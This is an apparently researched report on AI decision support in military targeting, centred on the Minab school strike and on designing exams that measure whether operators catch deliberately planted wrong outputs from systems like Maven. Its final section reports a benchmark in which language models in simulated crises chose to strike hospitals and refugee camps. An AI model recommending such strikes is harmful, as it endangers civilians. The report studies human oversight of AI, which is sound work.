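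As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Investigators submitted them to Centcom in April, according to KEYT. In May the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). More may emerge in 2027, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*, plan wide-ranging investigations of the war.

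The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Centcom has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the main database, and the new flags create a training problem. Some users already expected warnings that Maven didn't give. Now that it gives some, they may find it even harder to remember that a target without a flag can still be a school.

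### Review time per target

War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that one person considered every target in turn over the full 24 hours. A better estimate would account for the number of staff, which is known for Centcom's civilian-harm team, whose job was to protect civilians. That team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, after Hegseth cut such teams across the Pentagon.

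If this team of ten had to look at 1,000 targets once each in one 12-hour day without a break, it would have 120 person-hours, or 7,200 minutes, which is 7.2 minutes per target. The table shows the same calculation for a team of one and for a review spread over two days.

| Reviewers | One day | Two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |

In 43 seconds, a reviewer can read the label, confirm that the coordinates match and glance at one picture. The Minab school would probably be approved as a target, because its label said Revolutionary Guard. In seven minutes, the reviewer can also check the picture's date, compare it with a recent one and search for the address. That search might have been enough to identify the school, since Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings. Fourteen minutes is still too short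 for a proper civilian-harm review, which includes mapping the area, estimating who is there and working out less dangerous ways to strike. If that review took two hours, one person could complete six of the 1,000 targets in a day, and ten people could complete 60.

These figures are limits under simple assumptions, and nobody has published the real review times. The military had known about many of the targets for years, and intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers also helped check them. The first day was unusual too, since 13,000 targets in a month is about 430 a day. Officials say no one from the civilian-harm team looked at the site of the school at Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. It's uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

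Spreading the reviews over more time could also help, without requiring reviewers to work faster. A half-hour check of each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Centcom would need about 42 reviewers to finish in one day, but three could finish in two weeks. This works for fixed targets such as buildings, which will still be there. Targets that appear during the fighting can't wait that long, so the number of reviewers on shift limits how many can be checked.

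### Six hours of instruction

The U.S. Army was still developing its Maven training when the war began. Its article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes a week of instruction for future trainers that ended on 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab. It also describes plans for an eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. The official in charge of the training plan said that "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible.

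By June the operator course had become shorter. *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists two hours of training for senior leaders, six for basic operators and 40 for "builders", who make their own applications in Maven. It describes the operator course as covering mapping and layering data. The builders' course covers importing, transforming and displaying data, according to DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*. This training suits people who will run a headquarters map, but it doesn't prepare them to ask how old a target's classification is, or to know which errors they must catch because the software won't.

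These courses cannot fairly be blamed for Minab, because they serve Army command posts and most of them came after the strike. Centcom's targeting staff may have had different and longer preparation that nobody has described publicly. Soldiers also learn the law elsewhere. But six hours is less than a third of the 20-hour course after which physicians still did badly when given faulty advice. The number of users also keeps growing, and in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

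### What cases cannot show

People investigate disasters, but they have no reason to investigate cases in which an analyst noticed a playground at a recommended target and removed it from the list. Minab is one known error among some 13,000 strikes. Without knowing how many other strikes were mistakes, or how many mistakes operators caught, nobody can say whether Maven's users did better or worse than earlier planners who used paper maps. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't say whether its tools make things better or worse.

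Some failures also attract more attention than others. A strike on a school full of children causes an international scandal, and shooting down an ally's Tornado jet leads to a formal inquiry because the ally wants answers. A wrongly identified man killed at home in Gaza may be recorded as a fighter. Public cases are therefore a poor guide even to failures, and probably overrepresent errors that are easy to see afterwards.

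Even a good inquiry has trouble separating the effects of poor training from those of poor procedure, because the two usually occur together. The Patriot crew had learned to trust the system, but they also had overly broad missile criteria, no link to headquarters and rules that allowed them to fire. At Minab, the database was wrong, the planning was rushed, and the civilian-harm team was absent. Correcting any one of these faults might have prevented the strike, but that doesn't show how much a better training course would have achieved with the other faults still in place.

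The unpublished inquiry into Minab could show whether anyone had told the targeting staff that Maven did not check the age of its sources. If nobody had, an hour of instruction might have removed a dangerous assumption. If they had been taught this and relied on the system anyway, another hour of the same instruction would probably have changed little.

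## How a pre-deployment test could be built

Even if someone had told Centcom's staff what Maven did not check, they might not have absorbed it. To find out before a war whether operators have absorbed such a warning, a force has to show them wrong outputs and see what they do. None of the armed forces discussed so far has published a test like this. The design proposed below is based on the experiments, training trials and cases, and on how other professions examine people.

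In the core of the test, the operator studies a case, answers alone, sees the system's output and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies used this sequence. But 20 of the 22 relied on lay participants, so the format has been used much less with people who do the task for a living. One recent exception is *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts made an estimate alone and then another with AI advice.

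### Deciding what to test

The United States already tests individuals on a closely related skill. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out a five-day course for analysts who estimate the damage a strike would do to civilians and their property. Students have 90 minutes for a practical exam and 60 minutes for a written one, and must score at least 80 per cent on each. Anyone who fails either exam must repeat the whole course before trying again. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material.

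After the exams, students get a one-hour introduction to software that automates the estimate. The exams don't cover this software, because of software limitations at individual schools. The qualification therefore shows that an analyst can produce an estimate without the software, but not what she will do when the software gives a different estimate. It also doesn't test the legal question of whether the harm would be excessive.

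A new test should start from the decisions that each job involves. The *GPC Program Handbook* (2025) describes how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces American imagery and map intelligence, builds its certifications. Practitioners analyse the tasks in a job, agree on the knowledge it requires and write the questions. For a targeting post, the same analysis would list what the person sees, what they may decide, how long they have and which errors nobody else is likely to catch. For some Maven users, those errors would include failing to notice that a target's classification is old, which a general exam for "AI users" would probably not test for.

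### Writing the scenarios

Each scenario needs a case file with the kind of material the operator normally works from, such as video, a map, an intercept and a report from the ground. The operator then chooses one of three answers: the attack may go ahead, it may not, or more information is needed. An operator who chooses the third has to say what information they want and where they would get it. Without the third answer, examiners could not test the rule on doubt.

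*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on defences against drones, describes a useful way to write scenarios, varying the legal basis for the operation and the type of conflict under IHL as well as the threat, weather, landscape and people involved. A targeting test could use the same video twice and change one line of the accompanying file, so that the men unloading a lorry are soldiers in one version and a relief agency's staff in the other. An operator who gives the same answer for both versions has judged the video without applying the law.

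Researchers have also begun to write targeting scenarios for machines. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses IHL's rules on attacks to assess how language models choose targets. An army might save time by reusing some of the paper's material, but candidates could read it before the test, and a tidy written summary would spare them much of an analyst's work.

The scenarios also have to be balanced so that an operator can't pass by following a simple habit. If every wrong output recommended an unlawful strike, an operator could do well by refusing all strikes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem in an experiment on fake hotel reviews by using equal numbers of fake reviews the AI got right, fake reviews it got wrong, genuine reviews it got right and genuine reviews it got wrong. A test with 40 scenarios could have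 30 right outputs, half favouring a strike and half opposing one, and 10 wrong outputs divided in the same way. Some of the right outputs should warn of civilians the operator is likely to have missed, because ignoring such a warning can also kill people.

### Three kinds of seeded error

A seeded error is a wrong or incomplete output that examiners plant to see whether the operator catches it. The simplest kind is a wrong fact. Suppose the software labels a well-drilling lorry a rocket launcher. An operator who watches the whole video clip can see that the label is wrong, because the crew lowers pipes into the ground and water comes up.

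An output can also combine a correct fact with a wrong legal conclusion. The software might accurately report that a man telephones an enemy commander every evening, and recommend him as a target. The file shows that he is the commander's brother and runs a pharmacy, and contains no sign that he takes part in the fighting. More video would not correct the error, because the calls are real. The operator has to know that phoning a relative does not amount to taking a direct part in hostilities.

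The third kind is a missing warning. American forces keep lists of "no-strike entities", places that they must protect from attack, under rules set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). In the scenario, a school has moved into a building beside the target. A patrol report in the file mentions the move, but nobody has updated the list, so the screen shows no alert. The information on the screen is accurate but leaves out the school, which the operator has to notice from the patrol report.

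The file must contain some evidence of every seeded error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If nothing in the file contradicts the system's label for a lorry, an operator who accepts that label has not made an avoidable mistake. Before using a scenario, examiners should give it to a few experienced people without the system's output and check that most of them find the answer.

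When the system gives no warning, operators in normal work may stop examining the file, but a test that asks them to answer before seeing the output makes them examine it. A good result could then mean only that the test made them look. One remedy is a second set of scenarios in which the output appears at once, as it does in service. For each scenario, half the operators would see the output and half would not, and examiners would compare the two groups. This would show how much the missing warning lowers the unit's accuracy, but not what any one operator would have answered without the output.

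### Two answers and the reasons for them

In the main set, the operator records a first answer, a confidence rating and a few lines of reasons covering the relevant facts, the applicable rule and anything still to check. The answer is then locked where the software cannot access it. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, without this record nobody can tell whether the AI's advice led an operator into a mistake or the operator would have made it anyway.

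The output should then appear exactly as it does in service, with the same confidence figures, colours and explanations. Examiners shouldn't assume that explanations will help the operator catch wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

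After seeing the output, the operator answers again, rates their confidence and explains what, if anything, changed their mind. "The patrol report mentions a school, and I had missed it" is a good reason to change an answer. "The system gave it 93 per cent" is a weaker reason, unless the operator knows how often the system is right when it gives such a figure in these conditions.

An operator's reasons matter most when she and the system agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance from the answers at all in those cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion. An operator may rightly approve a strike on a barracks while accepting a damage estimate that leaves out the houses behind it. Her reasons might reveal this mistake even though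 her two answers are identical.

Candidates should get no results until the end of the test, because feedback after each scenario would train them during the exam. They should then go through every seeded error with an instructor, and the examiners should retire those scenarios before future candidates hear about them.

### A good total and a bad habit

Suppose an operator completes 40 scenarios, and the system's output is right in 30 and wrong in 10. Before seeing the outputs, she answers 32 correctly, 24 where the system is right and 8 where it is wrong. After seeing them, she corrects 4 of her 6 errors where the system is right, but abandons 3 of her 8 correct answers where it is wrong. She stays wrong in the two scenarios that both she and the system got wrong.

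| First answer | Output | Scenarios | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 33 |

Her total rises from 32 to 33, so the system seems to have helped slightly. Her helpful switch rate is 4/6, or 67 per cent, which is fairly good. But when she was right and the system was wrong, she switched to the system's answer in 3 of 8 cases, a harmful switch rate of 37.5 per cent.

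The total doesn't show this because it reflects only the difference between the four corrections and the three abandoned answers. A colleague who abandoned none of the 8 and corrected 1 of the 6 would also finish on 33, as would one who abandoned 5 and corrected all 6. A force that looked only at totals could not tell these three people apart, though they would behave very differently with a faulty system.

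Her total also counts as a success by the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, who consider reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Her 33 beats both her own 32 and the system's 30. They accept that legal or ethical requirements might call for a different standard, and targeting is surely such a case. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) warn more generally against confusing how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. Yet 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured final accuracy.

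The total also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an enemy learns to fool it, so that half of its 40 outputs are wrong, and the operator's habits and unaided accuracy stay the same. She would abandon about 6 correct answers and fix fewer than 3 mistakes, so her total would fall from 32 unaided to about 29 with the system. At these switch rates, the system lowers her accuracy once it errs in more than about 31 per cent of cases. Testers can calculate that threshold from her two switch rates, but not from her score of 33 alone.

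Examiners should also record the direction of each harmful switch. A user who abandons a correct refusal would be approving an unlawful attack. Abandoning a correct approval would let a lawful target go, which may seriously harm the user's own side but doesn't breach the rules on attack.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Eight opportunities are far too few to measure anyone's harmful switch rate. For a result of 3 out of 8, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 76 per cent, so the operator could be fairly reliable or could give in most of the time. A perfect 8 out of 8 would also be weak evidence of reliability, because someone who gives in one time in ten would achieve it 43 per cent of the time.

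Engineers who inspect spacecraft for cracks have the same problem. NASA requires evidence, with 95 per cent confidence, that an inspector and method will find at least 90 per cent of flaws of a given size. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one approved way of showing this, which requires at least 29 flawed specimens. The inspector also has to examine metal without flaws, because someone who reported flaws everywhere would find all the real ones.

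Examiners need 29 seeded errors without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an operator's harmful switch rate is below 10 per cent. An operator who abandons correct answers 10 per cent of the time has a 0.9 chance of holding firm on each seeded error, so her chance of holding firm on all 29 is 0.9^29, or 4.7 per cent. With 28 errors it would be 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit. If the examiners allow one failure, they need 46 seeded errors. To show a rate below 5 per cent, they need 59 without a failure.

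A wrong output counts towards the 29 only if the operator at first judged that scenario correctly. If she is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, the test needs about 36 wrong outputs to reach 29. If a quarter of all outputs are wrong, it needs about 145 scenarios, or 24 hours of testing at ten minutes each.

The test would also fail many good operators. Someone whose true harmful switch rate is 5 per cent, half the limit, would have only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 errors without a harmful switch. High failure rates are normal in demanding practical tests, though often for other reasons. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that first-attempt pass rates on a test that simulates fieldwork are rarely above 50 per cent, even for experienced, certified inspectors. An army that urgently needs operators will be tempted to allow retakes, but someone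 with a true rate of 10 per cent would have a 13 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries.

ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* states that the arithmetic also requires the chance of success to be the same on every trial. Cracks of one size roughly meet this condition, but errors as different as a well-drilling lorry and a missing school do not. An operator might catch every wrong label and accept every wrong legal conclusion. If 30 seeded errors include 10 of each of three kinds, holding firm on all 10 of one kind shows only that her harmful switch rate for that kind is probably below 26 per cent. Strong evidence on all three kinds would take 29 errors of each.

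A short test is much better at identifying a bad operator than at confirming a good one. Someone with a true harmful switch rate of 10 per cent would abandon three or more of eight correct answers only about 4 per cent of the time. The true rate for the woman in the example may be lower than 37.5 per cent, but her result is already good reason to keep her off the system until she has had more training.

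### Certifying a person or a unit

Pooling results across a unit solves much of the problem of small samples. If 12 operators each have 8 chances to make a harmful switch, the unit has 96. If they make 12 harmful switches in total, the rate is 12.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 21 per cent if the operators are about equally likely to switch. That is precise enough to compare two courses or two versions of the software.

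But it is hard to judge any one person from an average. The 12 harmful switches could come from 12 people who each gave in once, or from three who gave in half the time and nine who never did. If one of those three approves targets on the night shift, the unit's average doesn't make that person's approvals any safer.

NASA uses both approaches. For five common inspection methods, it sets standard flaw sizes that most trained and certified inspectors should be able to find, so it does not require each of them to take the detection test. According to slides by Prosser (2023), the original study aimed for sizes at which 95 per cent of inspectors would meet the requirement. Where the standard methods don't apply, each inspector has to pass the test and retake it periodically.

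This division is sensible but carries over to targeting only in part. A crack of a given size is as hard to see one year as the next, while software updates and enemy deception change which errors operators have to catch. A unit's results should therefore lapse when the system, the theatre or much of the staff changes. Until then, the pooled results could support a decision to deploy the system with that unit. Each operator would also take a shorter individual test, which would identify those who are clearly unsafe but would not certify the rest to within a few percentage points.

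### What counts as a right answer

Because some legal questions have only a range of acceptable answers, examiners should sort the scenarios into two groups before anyone sits the test.

In the clear cases, the text of the law and the facts in the file determine the answer. For example, the pharmacist's calls to his brother do not make him a lawful target, however many there are. Several lawyers should answer each clear case independently, without seeing the system's output. If they disagree, the case is not clear, and the test writers should rewrite it or move it to the other group. Only clear cases should count toward the harmful and helpful switch rates.

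The contested cases are mostly about proportionality, where trained officers and specialists differ widely. Medicine has a format for such questions, the script concordance test. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as assessing reasoning in ambiguous situations by comparing candidates with a panel of experts. The candidate reads a short case and a proposed action, then receives a new piece of information and rates how it affects the proposal, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. The panel's answers form the key. If eight of 13 experts choose −1 and four choose 0, an answer of −1 typically earns full credit and 0 earns half.

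A test question on targeting might describe a proposed strike on a fuel depot at noon, then add that the clinic next door closes at four. Officers who disagree on an acceptable number of deaths might still agree that the added fact makes a noon strike harder to justify. Examiners can avoid much of the disagreement about numbers by asking whether the new fact makes the strike easier or harder to justify.

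An army should not let the people who write the cases also supply the answer key, because writers tend to know which answer they had in mind. For a test in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, 13 geriatricians who had played no part in writing the cases supplied the key. The panelists' experience also affects the scores. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against panels of 20 doctors. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of junior doctors, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. If the pass mark were 68, the median student would pass only with the junior doctors as the panel.

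Candidates can also default to a safe answer. According to *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, choosing 0 for every question inflates the score. Limiting the number of questions to which most experts answer 0 reduces the advantage, but may leave out important cases. Candidates could use "More information is necessary" in the same way in the targeting scenarios, so some scenarios must have complete files and a target that will soon be out of reach.

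*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers German-speaking countries, warns that expert panels can misunderstand the five-point scale and repeats a recommendation to use three points instead. For the depot case, the options "harder to justify", "no difference" and "easier to justify" would probably be enough.

A panel's range should never override the law. If four of 13 officers think a warning to civilians is pointless when it would be feasible and have no drawback, their answer should earn no credit. For answers within the range, most of the marks should go to the officer's reasons, which two examiners could mark independently. An officer who sets the limit at 40 deaths and one who sets it at 90 could then both pass, but one who writes only "below the threshold" would not.

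Examiners can still measure how far the system moves someone on a contested question. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses the "non-combatant casualty value", a concept from American military practice, as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. Suppose an officer sets a limit of 40 civilian deaths, sees that the system's threshold is 100, and raises her limit to 70. Her "weight of advice" is 0.5, because she moved 30 of the 60 deaths that separated her first figure from the system's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this as a common measure of how people rely on advice, and distinguishes it from measuring whether they should have relied on it.

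The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the suggestions an average weight of about 0.5, so they moved roughly halfway toward them. That can be wise for a factual estimate, since the average of two independent guesses is often more accurate than either one. It is harder to defend for a limit on civilian deaths, because a suggested limit adds no information about the target or the people near it. The officer should have to explain the move, but she shouldn't fail the test because of the weight alone.

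### Setting the pass mark

The collateral damage course sets a pass mark of 80 per cent for both of its exams. A fixed mark is easy to administer, but it ignores how hard the questions are. The Angoff method, common in medical education, bases the mark on expert judgements of each question. Each judge imagines 100 borderline candidates and estimates how many would answer the question correctly (*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*). The organisers average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark. If three judges say 60, 70 and 80, the question contributes 0.7 of a mark. Forty such questions would give a pass mark of 28.

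The pass mark depends on how the judges imagine the borderline candidate. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that they often have only a phrase such as "minimally acceptable" to guide them. For targeting, the borderline candidate could be described concretely as an operator whom the judges would only just trust to work alone with the system on a busy night shift. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are 'Deployment Ready' Using Standard Setting* applied methods of this kind to a similar question in health care and says that a panel must first agree on a definition of minimal competence.

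Recommendations on panel size vary. The health-worker study cites research suggesting at least six judges if they discuss their ratings and ten if they don't. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a computer simulation, found about 15 judges sufficient for a test of 80 or more questions and recommends at least 20 for a test with fewer than 15. It also favours mixing levels of expertise, unless clear evidence shows that experts are no stricter than the others. *Standard setting* cites recommendations ranging from 5 to 30 judges. In its own small exercise, only three judges repeated their ratings later, with moderately good consistency.

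None of this makes the pass mark objective. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* acknowledges that no gold standard exists and that the result depends on the method and the panel. But a panel can explain and defend the mark it sets, which it could not do for an arbitrary round number.

The Angoff method suits the unaided answers, but it is a poor way to set a limit on harmful switches. The judges might estimate that 75 of 100 borderline operators would keep a correct answer when the system disagreed. The test would then accept a harmful switch rate of 25 per cent merely because borderline operators behave that way. The limit should depend on how much harm the force is prepared to risk, which is for commanders and their lawyers to decide.

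Testers can roughly estimate how many wrong outputs would get past an operator. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and an operator working alone would judge 16 of those 20 correctly. If she abandoned her correct judgement for the system's wrong output in 37.5 per cent of those 16 cases (her harmful switch rate), she would let through 6. If she also accepted the 4 she would have misjudged alone, the total would be 10. Cutting her harmful switch rate to 10 per cent would reduce the total to between 5 and 6. Even at a rate of zero, the 4 would remain, and catching them would require better skills, a second source or another person.

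The test could set separate pass marks for unaided accuracy, harmful switches, helpful switches and reasons. With a single combined score, an operator who knows the treaty well could pass despite following wrong outputs.

### Commanders and legal advisers

Commanders need a different test from analysts because they may never see the video. They usually decide from a briefing, so their scenarios should use one. The briefing might present the software's label under an analyst's name, or "probable" might have become "confirmed" as the information moved up the chain of command. The examiners would record whether the commander asks where the label came from, how old it is and who checked it, and then whether he or she applies the law correctly to the answers. Some briefings should be both reliable and urgent, so that a commander who sends every briefing back for more work also fails.

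Legal advisers need a different exercise. Testers should plant an error in a case file and first give the advisers only the papers they would get in service, which may or may not reveal the error. The advisers answer, then see the full file and answer again. If most advisers catch the error only in the full file, the force has to change what it sends them. If they miss it in the full file too, they need training.

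A few scenarios should go through the whole chain, with each person recording an answer before any discussion. Suppose an analyst and a lawyer each miss one error in ten. Only one error in a hundred will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but about one in ten will if the lawyer simply accepts the analyst's label. A force that counts two signatures as two checks needs to know whether the lawyer is judging independently.

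Senior officers will have little time for testing. In two hours, a general might complete a dozen scenarios, three of them with seeded errors. That is enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to certify anyone. Pooling results from many commanders would at least show whether briefings of this kind mislead them.

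## How to check that the test predicts performance

An operator who passes the test has caught planted errors in a quiet room. A force that then puts her on the night shift assumes she will also catch real errors months later, while monitoring a radio. Psychologists use the word validity for how well the evidence supports such an assumption. Validity depends on how the score is used, so a test could be good enough to decide who needs another week of training but not who may approve strikes alone.

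The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, describes five kinds of validity evidence. The table applies them to the targeting test.

| Kind of evidence | What the force would have to show |
|---|---|
| Content | The scenarios cover the decisions and system errors that operators meet in the job |
| How people reach answers | Operators catch a seeded error by checking the facts and applying the law, not because it looks planted |
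| Consistency | An operator gets much the same result with new scenarios or a different examiner |
| Relation to later performance | People with better scores make better decisions in a staffed exercise weeks later |
| Consequences | Fewer unlawful approvals, without more rejections of correct outputs or cuts to other checks |

Consistency is hard to achieve. In the strict design with 29 seeded errors, an operator with a true harmful switch rate of 5 per cent passes about 23 per cent of the time. If she took the test twice with no change in ability, her two results would agree only about 65 per cent of the time. A result that unstable can't predict much else, which is another reason to report her rates and their margins of error as well as a pass or fail.

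### Six weeks later, in a headquarters

The most convincing evidence would come from a staffed exercise. Operators take the test, and six weeks later they work a simulated shift with the usual colleagues, radios and queue of targets. The system makes a few planted errors, and assessors who don't know anyone's test score record which ones each operator misses. Operators who failed the test need to take part too, which is safe in a simulation, so that the force can check whether they miss more errors than those who passed.

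Suppose 120 operators take part, half of whom passed the test, and each sees 200 outputs, of which 4 are wrong. Each half sees 240 errors in total. If those who passed miss 48 and those who failed miss 96, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, and the force would have good reason to use the test. The force would still know little about any one operator, because each saw only four errors.

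Results from other tests suggest that the targeting test may predict performance only modestly. Situational judgement tests describe a work problem and ask candidates to choose or rate possible responses. A 2007 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel and colleagues found that their average correlation with job performance was about 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, about 58 of every 100 people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half at work, compared with 50 if the test were useless. This helps an employer choose among thousands of applicants, but it is a poor basis for letting one captain approve strikes. The targeting test may do better because it uses the real interface and material. Researchers would need about 115 operators, far more than most targeting cells employ, to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as low as 0.26.

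A small video game trial by Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, comes closer to the mistake that matters here because it studied why people shoot civilians in a simulator. According to Labroots, 88 young adults played a Nintendo Wii game in which they had to shoot armed people quickly and spare unarmed ones. They also took computer tests of visual search and of how well they could withhold a response. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?*, people who were poor at withholding a response shot more civilians, and some participants then practised that skill in three one-hour sessions. The association's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that they tended to shoot fewer civilians afterwards, while people who had practised visual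 search showed no change.

A validation study for the targeting test should check the same two things: whether the score predicts the error, and whether improving the skill reduces it. A reduction would suggest that the test measures a cause of the error. But the game included no advice from a system and no legal question beyond whether someone was armed. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of this kind used untrained people, simulated weapons or both. When the results came out, the researchers did not yet know how long the training's effects would last (Duke Today, 2015).

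### Why rare errors get through

A good score can also mislead if the errors that users must spot are too common in the test. People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally easy to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

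*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets become rare, searchers become less willing to report one, decide faster that there isn't one, and look at fewer objects. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. A short, tense exam gives people little chance to daydream, so it would hide much of this problem.

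Suppose an operator misses 10 per cent of the errors in a test where a quarter of the outputs are wrong. In service, the system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. She would miss 2 of these errors at her test rate, but 8 if her miss rate quadrupled. Looking for a weapon in an X-ray differs from reviewing a recommended strike, so four is not a suitable correction factor. But she would probably still miss a larger share of errors when they are rare, so a test with many errors would overstate how well she would perform in service.

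The test might still rank operators correctly. *XRIndex*, a paper on a short screening tool for people who inspect X-ray images, defends using equal numbers of images with and without threats. It argues that the rarity of threats mostly affects how willing people are to report one, not how well they can tell a threat from a harmless object. If so, the best operators in a test where errors are common would also be the best in service, though all of them would miss more errors in service than in the test.

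*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this defence. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10 per cent of which contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays. False reports did not increase, which suggests that the students had become better at finding Ts and not just readier to say yes. However, false reports were so uncommon throughout, at under 2.2 per cent, that a small rise would have been hard to see.

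A later experiment in the same study suggests that the extra displays helped mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback. Planting errors therefore changes the vigilance examiners are trying to measure.

### What airports learn from fake bombs

The airport software that inserts fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage also scores each screener. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these fakes. The researchers then asked 51 professional screeners to rate the realism of 600 of the images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie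 on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it.

Flaws or unrealistic situations affected 65 per cent of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those projected onto bags. Some of the 88 per cent may therefore reflect skill at spotting fake images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different source and probably from much harder cases, so unrealistic images can't explain the whole gap. But it does give a security manager reason to take little reassurance from the 88 per cent alone.

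The targeting test could have the same flaw if its planted labels were worded slightly differently from the system's real ones, or always appeared in scenarios with unusually detailed patrol reports. Examiners can check by mixing planted errors with genuine ones from the system's records and asking experienced analysts which are which. If the analysts can tell them apart better than by guessing, the planted errors need revising.

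Inserted errors also seem to help only with errors of the same kind, as failure training did in the Berlin spacecraft simulation. In another of Becker's experiments, 160 students looked for two letters, and for some of them the extra displays contained only one of the letters. Those students became no better at finding the other.

The test needs a second part in which few of the system's outputs are wrong. Operators could review 200 recorded outputs, 4 of them wrong, over several ordinary shifts, without knowing how many errors to expect. Comparing their miss rate there with their miss rate on similar errors in the main test would show how much the main test overstates their ability to catch errors.

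### Planting the system's own mistakes

Examiners who invent errors tend to invent ones they would notice themselves. Collecting mistakes the system actually makes is better, and a benchmark of language models' targeting choices shows how a force might start.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall put GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulated crises each. In each simulation, one model played all six imaginary nations for 14 turns, and each nation could choose three of 30 actions per turn. LLaMA-3.1 chose to strike a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth.

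Most operators would reject a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp, so these errors would make an easy test. Strikes on dual-use sites, which serve both civilians and the military, would be more useful, and all three models chose them an average of about 15 to 17 times per simulation. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on the facts, so a good scenario could use one of these recommendations and leave out a fact that changes the answer, such as that a targeted power station also supplies a hospital.

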